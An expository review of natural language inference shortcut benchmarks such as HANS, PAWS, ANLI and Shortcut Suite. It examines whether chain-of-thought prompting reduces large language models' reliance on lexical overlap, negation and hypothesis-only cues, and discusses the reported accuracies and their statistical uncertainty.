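# Whether chain-of-thought prompting overcomes lexical overlap, negation and hypothesis-only shortcuts in language inference

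## The test sets, the cues they expose, and the two ways of prompting

In natural language inference (NLI), a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and picks one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. Older work calls the task recognizing textual entailment. Researchers have long used it to test language understanding because doing it properly requires a grasp of word meaning, grammar, quantity and reference.

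A system can also do well at language inference by following a shortcut, a rule based on surface features of the sentences that gives the correct label on familiar data but fails when those features no longer predict the label. In 2018 and 2019, several groups built test sets to detect systems that do this. Later researchers gave the same sets to large language models, partly to learn whether these models do better when a prompt makes them write out their reasoning before they answer.

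### The task and its two training sets

For *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) showed paid online workers a photograph's caption without the photograph and had them write one new sentence for each label. The instructions gave an example for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field."

| Label | Hypothesis | Why |
|---|---|---|
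| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. | Dogs are animals and a field is outdoors. |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | The caption mentions neither the dogs' age nor a stick. |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. | The same dogs cannot be running and sitting at once. |

The contradiction holds only if both sentences describe the same scene. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two reports that a boat sank, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. The reports contradict each other if they describe the same boat, and are neutral if they may describe different boats. Tying both sentences to one photograph settles most such cases.

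The result was the Stanford NLI corpus, or SNLI, with 570,152 pairs from about 2,500 workers. A tenth of the pairs each got labels from four more people. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of those pairs, and all five agreed for 58%.

Photo captions are short and literal, so *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) repeated the exercise with premises from ten genres of English, including fiction, telephone conversations, travel guides and government reports. The resulting Multi-Genre NLI corpus, MNLI, has 433,000 pairs, 392,702 of them for training. Five of the ten genres appear only in the development and test data, so papers often report two MNLI scores, "matched" for genres the system saw in training and "mismatched" for the rest. The labels are human judgments, and an individual worker's label matched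 the majority label 88.7% of the time.

### What the hypothesis gives away

Workers who must quickly write three sentences for each premise fall into habits, several of which Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) identified in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. Workers wrote true sentences by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", or by making an exact number vaguer. They wrote possibly true sentences by adding a purpose or a cause. They often used negation to write false ones. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, one worker wrote that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since the example about the dogs contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause.

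These habits leave hypothesis-only cues, which are wording in the hypothesis that predicts the label without the premise. To measure them, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI it scored 53.9% (matched) and 52.3% (mismatched), compared with about 35% for the same baseline. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, did the same with a neural network on ten datasets and beat the baseline on six of them. They got 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on the MNLI development data.

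Newer models can still learn these cues. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, trained ELECTRA-Small, a compact language encoder, on SNLI. The model scored 89.4% with the premise and 61.6% without it. The phrase "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in the training hypotheses labeled contradiction and never in those with another label.

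A system that sees both sentences may not use the cues in the hypothesis. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into the pairs their hypothesis-only classifier got right (easy) and those it got wrong (hard), and ran full NLI systems on both parts. The best of three systems scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. On matched MNLI, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. These gaps are consistent with reliance on cues, though some of the hard pairs may be harder for other reasons. A pair that contains a cue can still be labelled correctly. "Animal" does follow from "dog", and a system that has learned this has learned something about English. The problem is that cue words are spread so unevenly across the labels that a system can usually guess the label from the word alone.

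Models can also exploit a cue in the same data that involves the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, as if the worker had just deleted a few words from it. The same is true of 0.2% of neutral and contradictory hypotheses.

### HANS

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a test for that kind of cue. They hypothesized that a system trained on MNLI might learn three heuristics, each of which would make it answer "entailment" too readily. Their test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), contains pairs on which each heuristic gives the right answer and pairs on which it gives the wrong one.

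| Heuristic | Say "entailment" if the hypothesis... | Entailment item | Non-entailment item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | reuses only words from the premise | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | is an unbroken stretch of the premise | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. |
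| Constituent | is a complete phrase or clause of the premise | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. |

The rules are nested, because every complete clause of a premise is also an unbroken stretch of it, and every unbroken stretch reuses the premise's words. McCoy and colleagues still kept the groups of items separate, so no lexical overlap item has a hypothesis that is also an unbroken stretch of its premise, and no subsequence item has a hypothesis that is also a complete clause of its premise.

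The HANS sentences come from templates, sentence frames with slots for nouns and verbs. Each of the three heuristics has ten templates, five for entailment and five for non-entailment. Each template produces 1,000 pairs, for a total of 30,000. The vocabulary is deliberately small and plain. Lawyers, actors and judges can all plausibly call, thank or advise one another, so a system gains nothing by guessing which event is more likely. Verbs had to appear at least 50 times in MNLI in the grammatical patterns that the test uses. HANS also merges neutral and contradiction into a single label, non-entailment, because the line between them was often unclear for these sentences.

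A system would learn such rules from MNLI mostly because they work there. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that fit the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that go against it. For the constituent heuristic, 1,004 pairs fit and 58 go against it. Of the 261 pairs that go against the overlap heuristic, 133 have a negation in the premise that the hypothesis drops, like "I don't care" and "I care". A system could handle those pairs by learning a second shortcut about negation while still using the overlap heuristic elsewhere.

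The strongest of the four systems they tested was BERT, a language model from Google that had first learned from a large body of general text. After training on MNLI it scored 84% on the MNLI test set. On HANS it looked like this:

| BERT's accuracy, 2019 | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment items | 95% | 99% | 98% |
| Non-entailment items | 16% | 4% | 16% |

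Guessing would give 50% in every cell. BERT got every item wrong that only swaps the subject and object, as when "The senators mentioned the artist" becomes "The artist mentioned the senators". The three other systems did even worse than BERT on the lexical overlap and constituent non-entailment items overall.

People also find HANS harder than MNLI, but their errors do not lean toward "entailment" as BERT's did. Online workers averaged 76% accuracy, with 75% on entailment items and 77% on non-entailment items. Three trained linguists averaged 97%, so the sentences are tricky but fair.

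McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the MNLI training data. After retraining on the mixture, BERT scored 100%, to the nearest percent, on all six parts of HANS. This suggests that its earlier errors came more from the training data than from an inability to represent grammar. But the added pairs did not always teach BERT the grammar. In one run, the researchers left out the passive sentences that are entailments but kept those that are not, and BERT then scored 0% on the ones left out. It had apparently replaced the old shortcut with a new one, that a passive premise means "non-entailment".

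A single score on HANS should be treated with some caution, because scores can vary widely between training runs of the same model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the starting weights of the final classifying layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the MNLI development set. On the lexical overlap non-entailment items they ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28%, and on the subject-object swaps from 0% to 66%. Scores also varied widely on some kinds of constituent item, ranging from 14% to 70% on non-entailed clauses introduced by words such as "unless". On other kinds of item they varied little, and no copy scored above 4% on the non-entailed passives. A difference of twenty points between two models on a slice of HANS may therefore be due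 only to chance in training, which can't be detected from ordinary test accuracy.

### Negation, scrambled words and adversarial writing

HANS does little to test whether models rely on negation words in the hypothesis. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) had already built a test for this in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*. They took every pair in the MNLI development set and added "and false is not true" to the end of the hypothesis. The added clause is always true, so the correct label does not change. For example, "The country's history has been turbulent" becomes "The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true", which still follows from a premise about an unusually turbulent past. A system that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction will get pairs like this one wrong.

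On the negation test, the accuracy of Naik and colleagues' best system on matched MNLI fell from 74.2% to 39.5%, not far above the 33% expected from random guessing. The negation word does not explain the whole drop, because the same system fell to 47.2% in a companion test that added "and true is true", which contains no negation. The presence of an odd extra clause was therefore associated with about 27 of the 35 points lost, and the version containing "not" with about 8 more. Later results on the negation test are best read alongside the companion figure.

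PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) tests for the overlap problem in a related task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" share every word but differ in meaning. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, made 108,463 paraphrase and non-paraphrase pairs with high word overlap. They swapped words of the same type within a sentence and kept only results that a language model scored as natural English. Swapping usually changes the meaning, so they also translated sentences into German and back, which usually preserves it. Human raters checked the pairs. A BERT model trained on ordinary question pairs scored over 90% on ordinary pairs but 33% on PAWS pairs from the same source. Adding about 12,000 PAWS examples to its training raised its PAWS score to 85%. Accuracy on HANS was similarly poor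 at first and improved quickly once the training data included HANS-like examples.

Adversarial NLI (ANLI) doesn't target a particular cue. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave each writer a short passage, a target label and a live model, and had the writer try hypotheses until the model got one wrong or the tries ran out. An item counted only if other people confirmed the writer's label. After each of three rounds, they trained a stronger model on the new data and had writers try to fool that model next. The test set holds 3,200 items, and hypothesis-only models do poorly on it. The first round's model scores 0% on that round's test items by construction. The strongest version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 53.7% over all three rounds even after training on ANLI. The items are hard relative to the models of 2019, and they mix many sorts of difficulty, including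 idiom, arithmetic and world knowledge. A gain on ANLI therefore shows that a model has improved, but not that it has stopped using a given shortcut.

### Direct and chain-of-thought prompting

The systems described so far all learned NLI from thousands of labeled pairs. A large language model can attempt the task from a written request, called a prompt, with no NLI training beyond whatever its general training contained. In direct prompting, the model gives the label immediately, while in chain-of-thought prompting it writes out some reasoning first.

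A zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples, and a few-shot prompt contains a handful. Combining the two choices gives four kinds of prompt, shown here with made-up wordings and a sentence pair from HANS.

| | Direct | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| **Zero-shot** | Premise: The doctor was paid by the actor. Hypothesis: The doctor paid the actor. Does the premise entail the hypothesis? Answer only yes or no. | The same pair and question, ending: Let's think step by step, then answer yes or no. |
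| **Few-shot** | Premise: The judge called the lawyer. Hypothesis: The lawyer called the judge. Answer: no. *(A few more solved pairs, then the new pair and "Answer:")* | Premise: The judge called the lawyer. Hypothesis: The lawyer called the judge. Reasoning: The judge made the call and the lawyer received it. The hypothesis reverses them. Answer: no. *(A few more such examples, then the new pair and "Reasoning:")* |

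Few-shot chain-of-thought prompting came first. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked solutions into the prompt and found that sufficiently large models then wrote out their own solutions and got more answers right. With eight such examples, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, achieved the best score at the time on a set of math word problems. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes the change as adding a chain of thought between the input and output of each example. The zero-shot form needs only an instruction, classically "Let's think step by step" (*A Survey of Large Language Models*, 2023).

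A model generates text one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the label depends on that reasoning as well as on the two sentences. This has an obvious appeal for a word problem with several sums, since each result can be used in the next step, but the appeal is less obvious for HANS. Wei and colleagues reported gains on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic tasks, most of which break into stages. "The doctor was paid by the actor" takes only one step, which is to work out who paid whom. Writing that step down might force the model to attend to the grammar, or the model might misread the sentence just as it would have done without the written step.

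The solved examples in a few-shot prompt show a model how to reason, but also which labels to expect and how often. Either could explain a rise in accuracy.

### Balanced accuracy

Because the HANS heuristics all push toward one answer, a model's score on half of the items means little without its score on the other half. Balanced accuracy puts the two together:

balanced accuracy = (accuracy on entailment items + accuracy on non-entailment items) ÷ 2

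A model that always answers "entailment" gets 100% of the entailment items right and 0% of the non-entailment items, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 50%. A model that always answers "non-entailment" also scores 50%. More generally, a model that answers "entailment" for a share *p* of the items, regardless of their content, gets about *p* of the entailment items and 1 − *p* of the others right, which averages to one half for any *p*.

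| Model | Entailment items | Non-entailment items | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "entailment" | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Always "non-entailment" | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Coin toss | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| BERT in 2019, mean over the three heuristics | 97 | 12 | 55 |

BERT's 55 is hardly better than the coin's 50. The table also shows how easily the non-entailment column can mislead when reported alone. The score there rises by 100 points from the top row to the second, although neither row involves reading the sentences. The rows differ only in answer preference, the tendency to give one label whatever the input. If a prompt that demands careful reasoning also makes a model less likely to answer "entailment", its non-entailment score will rise for that reason too.

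Balanced accuracy equals plain accuracy on the full HANS set because half the examples are entailment and half are non-entailment. The two measures differ when a researcher samples the labels unevenly or reports results for only some of the templates.

### The question

When a large language model writes out its reasoning before labeling a premise and hypothesis, does it stop relying on shared words, negation words and the wording of the hypothesis alone, or does its score change for some other reason?

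One view is that written reasoning makes models rely less on surface cues. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) found few-shot prompting insufficient and suggests that chain-of-thought prompting may succeed. A second view is that the reasoning leaves the heuristics in place and sometimes strengthens them. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) is a starting point for this view. The third view is that bigger models and better training account for most of the gains, whatever the prompt. It includes work such as *Lost in Inference* (2024), which revisits SNLI and MNLI with large models.

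## The view that written reasoning reduces reliance on surface cues

The first argument for this view is that a model prompted directly for a label has to analyze both sentences in a single pass through its layers. Written reasoning spreads this work over many passes, each of which can use the partial results already written.

### Who encouraged whom

Consider the premise "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The actor encouraged the lawyer." Every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, and in the same order, so the lexical overlap heuristic gives "entailment". The premise has only two extra words, "was" and "by", but they reverse the meaning. Getting the label right takes four steps:

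1. The premise is passive, so the lawyer did the encouraging.
2. The hypothesis is active, so the actor did the encouraging.
3. The two sentences therefore assign the roles in opposite ways.
4. The actor may or may not have encouraged the lawyer in return. The premise leaves this open, so the label is neutral, which HANS counts as non-entailment.

A model that answers directly must do all of this before it writes anything. A model that reasons in writing can start by restating the premise as "The lawyer encouraged the actor." That sentence has the same form as the hypothesis but with the nouns swapped, so the model can compare the two without interpreting the passive again. The difference in meaning now shows in the word order, which had made the original sentences look alike.

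Some evidence suggests that models have the information needed for the first step but give it little weight. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined how four models trained only to predict words (BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B) represent sentences internally. In all four, "the lawyer saved the author" was closer to "the author saved the lawyer", which has the opposite meaning, than to "the author was saved by the lawyer", which has the same meaning. People rating the similarity of such pairs showed the reverse pattern. Yet some of BERT's attention heads, the components that set how much each word draws on the others, tracked who acted on whom across a range of sentence structures. A written restatement could help a model use that information when choosing a label, though Denning and colleagues did not test this.

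Written steps can help in this way only if a model knows the grammar but fails to use it when answering directly. Some models don't need the help, such as GPT-4, which answered directly in the experiments described below and got every non-entailment item for lexical overlap right. Other models may not know the grammar well enough, and a model that misunderstands a passive such as "was encouraged by" can make the same mistake in its written steps. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) points out that HANS requires an understanding of passives and of adverbs such as "probably", which are rare in MNLI. Models trained on MNLI scored 56.2% on high-overlap non-entailment pairs from HANS, compared with 93.6% on such pairs from MNLI.

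The label also has to follow from the reasoning, and sometimes it doesn't. *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) describes a decoding method that raised accuracy on five reasoning benchmarks, mostly in cases where a model had written valid reasoning and then given an answer that did not follow from it. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) reports experiments on artificial arithmetic problems, in which models relied less on the written intermediate step when they could make a good guess at the answer without it. In language inference, word overlap may similarly let models guess the label without using the reasoning.

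### How Shortcut Suite works

The main direct evidence for this view comes from Shortcut Suite, a benchmark that Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* The benchmark has a standard set of 3,000 MNLI pairs, balanced across the labels, and test sets for six types of cue.

| Cue | Test items |
|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, subsequence, constituent | 3,000 HANS pairs for each heuristic, divided equally between labels and templates |
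| Negation | The standard pairs, with a true clause such as "and green is not red" added to the hypothesis |
| Position | The standard pairs, with a phrase such as "red is red" repeated five times at the start or end of the premise or hypothesis |
| Style | The standard pairs, with premises that a language model rewrote in biblical English |

The main experiments covered eight models: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4, Gemini-Pro, three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, ChatGLM3-6B and Mistral-7B. Each model was tested with direct and chain-of-thought prompting, with and without solved examples.

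The zero-shot reasoning prompt contains the two sentences, the instruction "Let's think step by step and make a 3-way decision", and definitions of the three labels, in that order. The model must then write a step-by-step analysis under the heading "Analysis" and one of the labels under "Answer".

This prompt includes no instruction to identify who did what. In one example, the premise was "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" and the hypothesis was "The professor recommended the bankers." Gemini-Pro wrote several steps, but none identified who made the recommendation. It wrote that the second sentence restated the first, and answered "entailment".

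### Results with and without reasoning

Yuan and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting "notably reduces shortcut reliance". They highlight the constituent non-entailment items, which were the hardest for most models. Reasoning raised GPT-4's accuracy on these items from 80.0% to 94.0% and Llama 2 13B's from 0.8% to 41.7%. The table shows all the zero-shot scores on non-entailment items and the scores on ordinary MNLI pairs. Arrows point from the direct prompting score to the chain-of-thought score.

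| Accuracy (%) | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | Ordinary MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 83.8 → 77.3 | 58.3 → 59.3 | 40.2 → 35.3 | 56.7 → 64.7 |
| GPT-4 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 73.5 → 61.3 | 80.0 → 94.0 | 85.6 → 81.3 |
| Gemini-Pro | 97.7 → 94.6 | 48.6 → 56.3 | 47.2 → 58.9 | 76.2 → 72.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.0 → 46.0 | 46.4 → 42.1 | 25.4 → 34.1 | 42.1 → 48.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 42.2 → 74.6 | 6.0 → 56.8 | 0.8 → 41.7 | 54.3 → 56.3 |
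| Llama 2 70B | 40.7 → 69.7 | 53.8 → 44.7 | 34.9 → 25.3 | 57.7 → 60.3 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 41.7 → 32.0 | 25.5 → 24.8 | 14.6 → 28.0 | 40.0 → 48.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.2 → 94.7 | 73.9 → 63.5 | 75.9 → 58.4 | 49.4 → 69.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.2 → 96.1 | 48.3 → 75.7 | 40.1 → 68.6 | 62.2 → 65.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 96.8 → 99.1 | 39.9 → 58.2 | 11.1 → 71.6 | 74.5 → 79.0 |

The best evidence here for the view comes from the two Llama 3 models, which appear only in an appendix to the paper. Reasoning raised all six of their non-entailment scores, one by 60 points, but all six entailment scores fell.

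Results from the eight main models give much weaker support. Of their 24 non-entailment scores, 11 rose with reasoning, 12 fell and one stayed the same. The average rose from 52.0% to 57.2%, but nearly all the increase came from Llama 2 13B, which had answered "entailment" to almost everything in two of the three sets. Without that model, the average went from 57.1% to 57.2%. Gains were most common on constituent items, where five of the eight models improved. Five models got worse on subsequence items, including GPT-4, which lost 12 points.

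The other cue types also give the view some support. With reasoning, six of the eight main models did better on the position set and seven did better on the negation set. On the style set, half did better and half did worse. GPT-4's result on the position set especially favors the view. Under direct prompting, its accuracy was 18 points lower on pairs with the repeated phrases than on ordinary MNLI pairs. With reasoning, the gap shrank to 6 points, mostly because its accuracy on the altered pairs rose.

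Reasoning lowered the ordinary MNLI scores of the two strongest main models, GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro. Yuan and colleagues suggest that advanced models may already understand simple datasets well enough to depend less on written reasoning. This could explain why scores didn't improve, but not why they fell. It also doesn't fit GPT-4's loss on subsequence items, where its score without reasoning was only 73.5%. Mistral-7B's results are also hard to explain, because reasoning raised its MNLI score by 20 points but lowered its score on all three sets of non-entailment items.

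Lituiev (2025) marked the paper's claim about chain-of-thought prompting as "Supported" in an open review, but objected that the results table splits accuracy by label only for the HANS sets, which makes the sets hard to compare.

### How the answers became scores

The reasoning prompt offers three labels, but HANS has only two, and Yuan and colleagues do not explain how they converted three labels to two. If they merged contradiction and neutral, as HANS does, a model that picks one of the three labels at random would get about 67% of non-entailment items and 33% of entailment items right. Llama 2 13B's 41.7% on constituent items would then be a large improvement but still well below chance. Yuan and colleagues put chance at 50%, which is correct only if a model has two equally likely options.

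The paper also omits the direct prompt. If that prompt offered two labels for HANS pairs, the third label in the reasoning prompt could by itself have made non-entailment answers more common. The code might have settled both points, but the linked repository was empty when Siket (2024) reviewed the paper in December 2024. Siket also asked whether the models' answers were randomly sampled and, if so, with what settings.

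The number of items is also unclear. The paper describes 3,000 pairs for each heuristic, or 1,500 per label. But all twelve HANS scores for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 with zero-shot reasoning match a whole number of correct answers out of 150 per label. For example, GPT-4's 61.3% is 92 out of 150. With 1,500 items per label, only about one score in seven would fit this pattern by chance, so it is very unlikely that all twelve would. These two models were therefore probably tested on a tenth of the stated number of items, perhaps to save money.

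GPT-4's direct score of 73.5% on the subsequence items does not fit 150 items, since 110 correct answers would give 73.3% and 111 would give 74.0%. The drop from 73.5% to 61.3% may therefore compare two different sets of items. With 150 items, the margin of error around 61.3% is about eight points either way. Having only five templates for each set of non-entailment items adds to the uncertainty, because a model that starts passing one template it had failed gains 20 points. GPT-4's 14-point gain on constituent items could reflect better handling of a single kind of sentence.

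### Evidence from later models

Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, tested five newer models with eight solved examples in the prompt. In one condition the examples had only labels. In another they also had explanations written by GPT-4o, and the model wrote its own explanation before answering. The scores are averages over four random selections of examples and test items. They cover all of HANS, so a model could not raise its score much just by answering "non-entailment" more often.

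| Accuracy (%) | HANS, labels only | HANS, with explanations | PAWS, labels only | PAWS, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.1 | 86.4 | 65.2 | 63.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.9 | 87.8 | 65.2 | 64.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.1 | 78.3 | 58.1 | 56.3 |
| Phi-4 14B | 81.0 | 84.1 | 69.5 | 68.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 74.7 | 78.5 | 48.6 | 46.6 |

In Honda and Oka's tests, explanations raised the HANS scores of four of the five models by one to five points. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, He, Wu and colleagues (2023) had found gains in all five models they tested when GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, though human-written ones lowered the scores of four. Honda and Oka also tried giving examples with labels but no explanations and adding the instruction "Let's think step by step". This raised GPT-4o's accuracy by a little over four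 points on each of the three rounds of ANLI.

Explanations were less helpful on PAWS, where they lowered all five models' scores, though by small amounts compared with the variation between runs. Many PAWS pairs differ only in which word fills which role, so naming the roles should have helped there if it helped anywhere. Models did better when prompted to write a reason for every possible label before choosing one. Compared with labels alone, this raised HANS accuracy in all five models, by as much as 12 points, and PAWS accuracy in four.

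## The view that written reasoning leaves the heuristics in place or strengthens them

A model's written reasoning can also use the shortcut. Given the premise "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and the hypothesis "The artist slept", a model that relies mainly on word overlap can write that the hypothesis appears in the premise and then wrongly answer "entailment". The written step may even make this error more likely, since the label then depends partly on a sentence that emphasizes the overlap.

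The main evidence for this view is an experiment in an appendix to *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, by Mueller, Webson, Petty and Linzen. Linzen had also worked on HANS.

### Ten models on HANS

Mueller and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, two from Google (PaLM and Flan-PaLM, a version trained further on instructions) and two from Meta (Llama 2 and CodeLlama, a version trained further on code). All ten date from 2023 or earlier.

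Each prompt contained eight solved examples from MNLI, followed by a pair from HANS. In the direct condition, the examples had only labels. In the reasoning condition, the model described the grammatical parts of both sentences before answering. The test used 100 HANS items for each combination of heuristic and label, or 600 in all. Few MNLI pairs go against the HANS heuristics, so eight ordinary examples would rarely include a counterexample.

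The table averages the scores over the three heuristics, with the largest losses on non-entailment items at the top. Arrows again point from direct prompting to chain-of-thought prompting.

| Accuracy (%) | Non-entailment items | Entailment items |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 82 → 2 | 58 → 99 |
| text-davinci-002 | 91 → 57 | 72 → 97 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 39 → 9 | 82 → 8 |
| code-davinci-002 | 81 → 59 | 92 → 97 |
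| text-davinci-003 | 70 → 48 | 97 → 100 |
| Llama 2 | 68 → 51 | 94 → 98 |
| GPT-4 | 64 → 58 | 97 → 97 |
| PaLM | 60 → 55 | 98 → 99 |
| Flan-PaLM | 39 → 46 | 100 → 100 |
| CodeLlama | 69 → 79 | 89 → 68 |

Non-entailment accuracy fell in eight of the ten models, while entailment accuracy rose or held steady in eight. Greater reliance on the heuristics would produce this pattern, and Mueller and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning "makes models more prone to relying on syntactic heuristics".

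Flan-PaLM and CodeLlama are the exceptions. CodeLlama gained 10 points on non-entailment items but lost 21 points on entailment items, so it was answering "entailment" less often on both kinds. Flan-PaLM improved on non-entailment items without such a loss on entailment items.

The heuristics don't explain the scores of gpt-3.5-turbo, which with reasoning got 8% of entailment items and 9% of non-entailment items right. Following the heuristics would have put the first score near 100%, and simply preferring one answer would have made the two scores add up to about 100%. If the model had given valid labels, it could have scored this low on both halves only by telling the two kinds of item apart and then giving the wrong label for each. It is much more likely that most of its output contained no label that the scoring could recognize. Its results are therefore weak evidence about shortcuts,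 and the evidence for the view comes from the other nine models.

### Where the failures lay

The averages combine one heuristic that most models handled well with two that they did not.

| Accuracy on non-entailment items (%) | Constituent | Subsequence | Lexical overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 85 → 6 | 76 → 0 | 86 → 0 |
| code-davinci-002 | 74 → 35 | 70 → 48 | 99 → 94 |
| text-davinci-002 | 88 → 38 | 86 → 48 | 98 → 84 |
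| text-davinci-003 | 61 → 11 | 50 → 34 | 99 → 99 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 9 → 12 | 27 → 11 | 82 → 5 |
| GPT-4 | 49 → 35 | 48 → 46 | 94 → 92 |
| PaLM | 27 → 13 | 57 → 57 | 97 → 94 |
| Flan-PaLM | 3 → 2 | 36 → 41 | 78 → 96 |
| Llama 2 | 27 → 11 | 78 → 51 | 99 → 91 |
| CodeLlama | 55 → 47 | 56 → 89 | 96 → 100 |

With reasoning, gpt-3.5-turbo and text-davinci-001 scored 12% or less in every column. The other eight models averaged 95% on lexical overlap items with direct prompting and 94% with reasoning. Their average fell from 60% to 52% on subsequence items and from 48% to 24% on constituent items. Every model except gpt-3.5-turbo did worse on constituent items with reasoning, though Flan-PaLM's score was already close to zero with direct prompting.

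These models had therefore mostly stopped making the error that BERT made in 2019 on sentences such as "The doctor was paid by the actor", and reasoning did not bring it back. They still accepted many hypotheses that appear word for word in the premise, such as "The actor danced" after "The doctor near the actor danced". Mueller and colleagues write in one version of the paper that reasoning reduced non-entailment scores to near chance or near zero, which fits most of the constituent column but not the lexical overlap column.

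The uneven losses are also evidence against the idea that reasoning made the models say "entailment" more often on all types of item. Text-davinci-003 fell from 61% to 11% on constituent items but stayed at 99% on lexical overlap items. A general drift toward "entailment" should have lowered its accuracy on lexical overlap items too, unless it gave the correct answers there very high probability. A general drift does adequately explain the results for text-davinci-001, which rose from 58% to 99% on entailment items and fell to almost zero on the rest.

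One possible reason for the difference is that a list of subjects, verbs and objects contains what a model needs for a passive sentence but not for a conditional one. In "If the artist slept, the actor ran", the artist is the subject of "slept", as in the hypothesis "The artist slept". The inference fails because of "if", which the list omits. A model could therefore list the parts of both sentences correctly and still wrongly conclude that the first entails the second.

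This experiment's conflict with Shortcut Suite is also most direct on constituent items, where reasoning lowered GPT-4's score by 14 points. In Shortcut Suite, reasoning with no solved examples in the prompt raised it by 14. The two experiments used different prompts and different samples of HANS, so each result may be right for its own conditions. Neither supports a general rule that reasoning helps or hurts on these items.

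### Chance, the baseline and the prompt

Each figure in the second table rests on 100 items. The standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* items is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

which is largest when *p* is 50%. With 100 items it is then 5 points, giving a 95% margin of about 10 points either way. With 300 items, as in the first table, the standard error is at most 2.9 points and the margin about 6. If the two conditions were separate samples of 300 items, the margin for the difference between them would be up to 8 points.

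The drops of 17 points or more in code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and Llama 2 are too large to be explained by the choice of items. The choice of items could explain the drops of about 6 points in GPT-4 and PaLM, and Flan-PaLM's 7-point rise is borderline.

When both conditions use the same items, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a sharper test, which is to analyze the difference on each question instead of comparing two overall scores. GPT-4 got 191 of the 300 non-entailment items right without reasoning and 173 with it, a net loss of 18. The overall scores would be the same if reasoning changed 24 answers from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right, or if it changed 69 from right to wrong and 51 from wrong to right. Chance would be a poor explanation for the loss in the first case but a reasonable one in the second.

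The formula is also unreliable near 0% and 100%. For text-davinci-001's score of 0 out of 100, it gives a margin of zero, as if the true rate were certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this kind of interval for small test sets and recommends better methods, one of which puts the true rate between 0% and about 4%. The paper also warns that test questions are often related. Those in HANS are, because the 100 non-entailment items for a heuristic come from five templates. The real uncertainty is therefore probably larger than the margins above.

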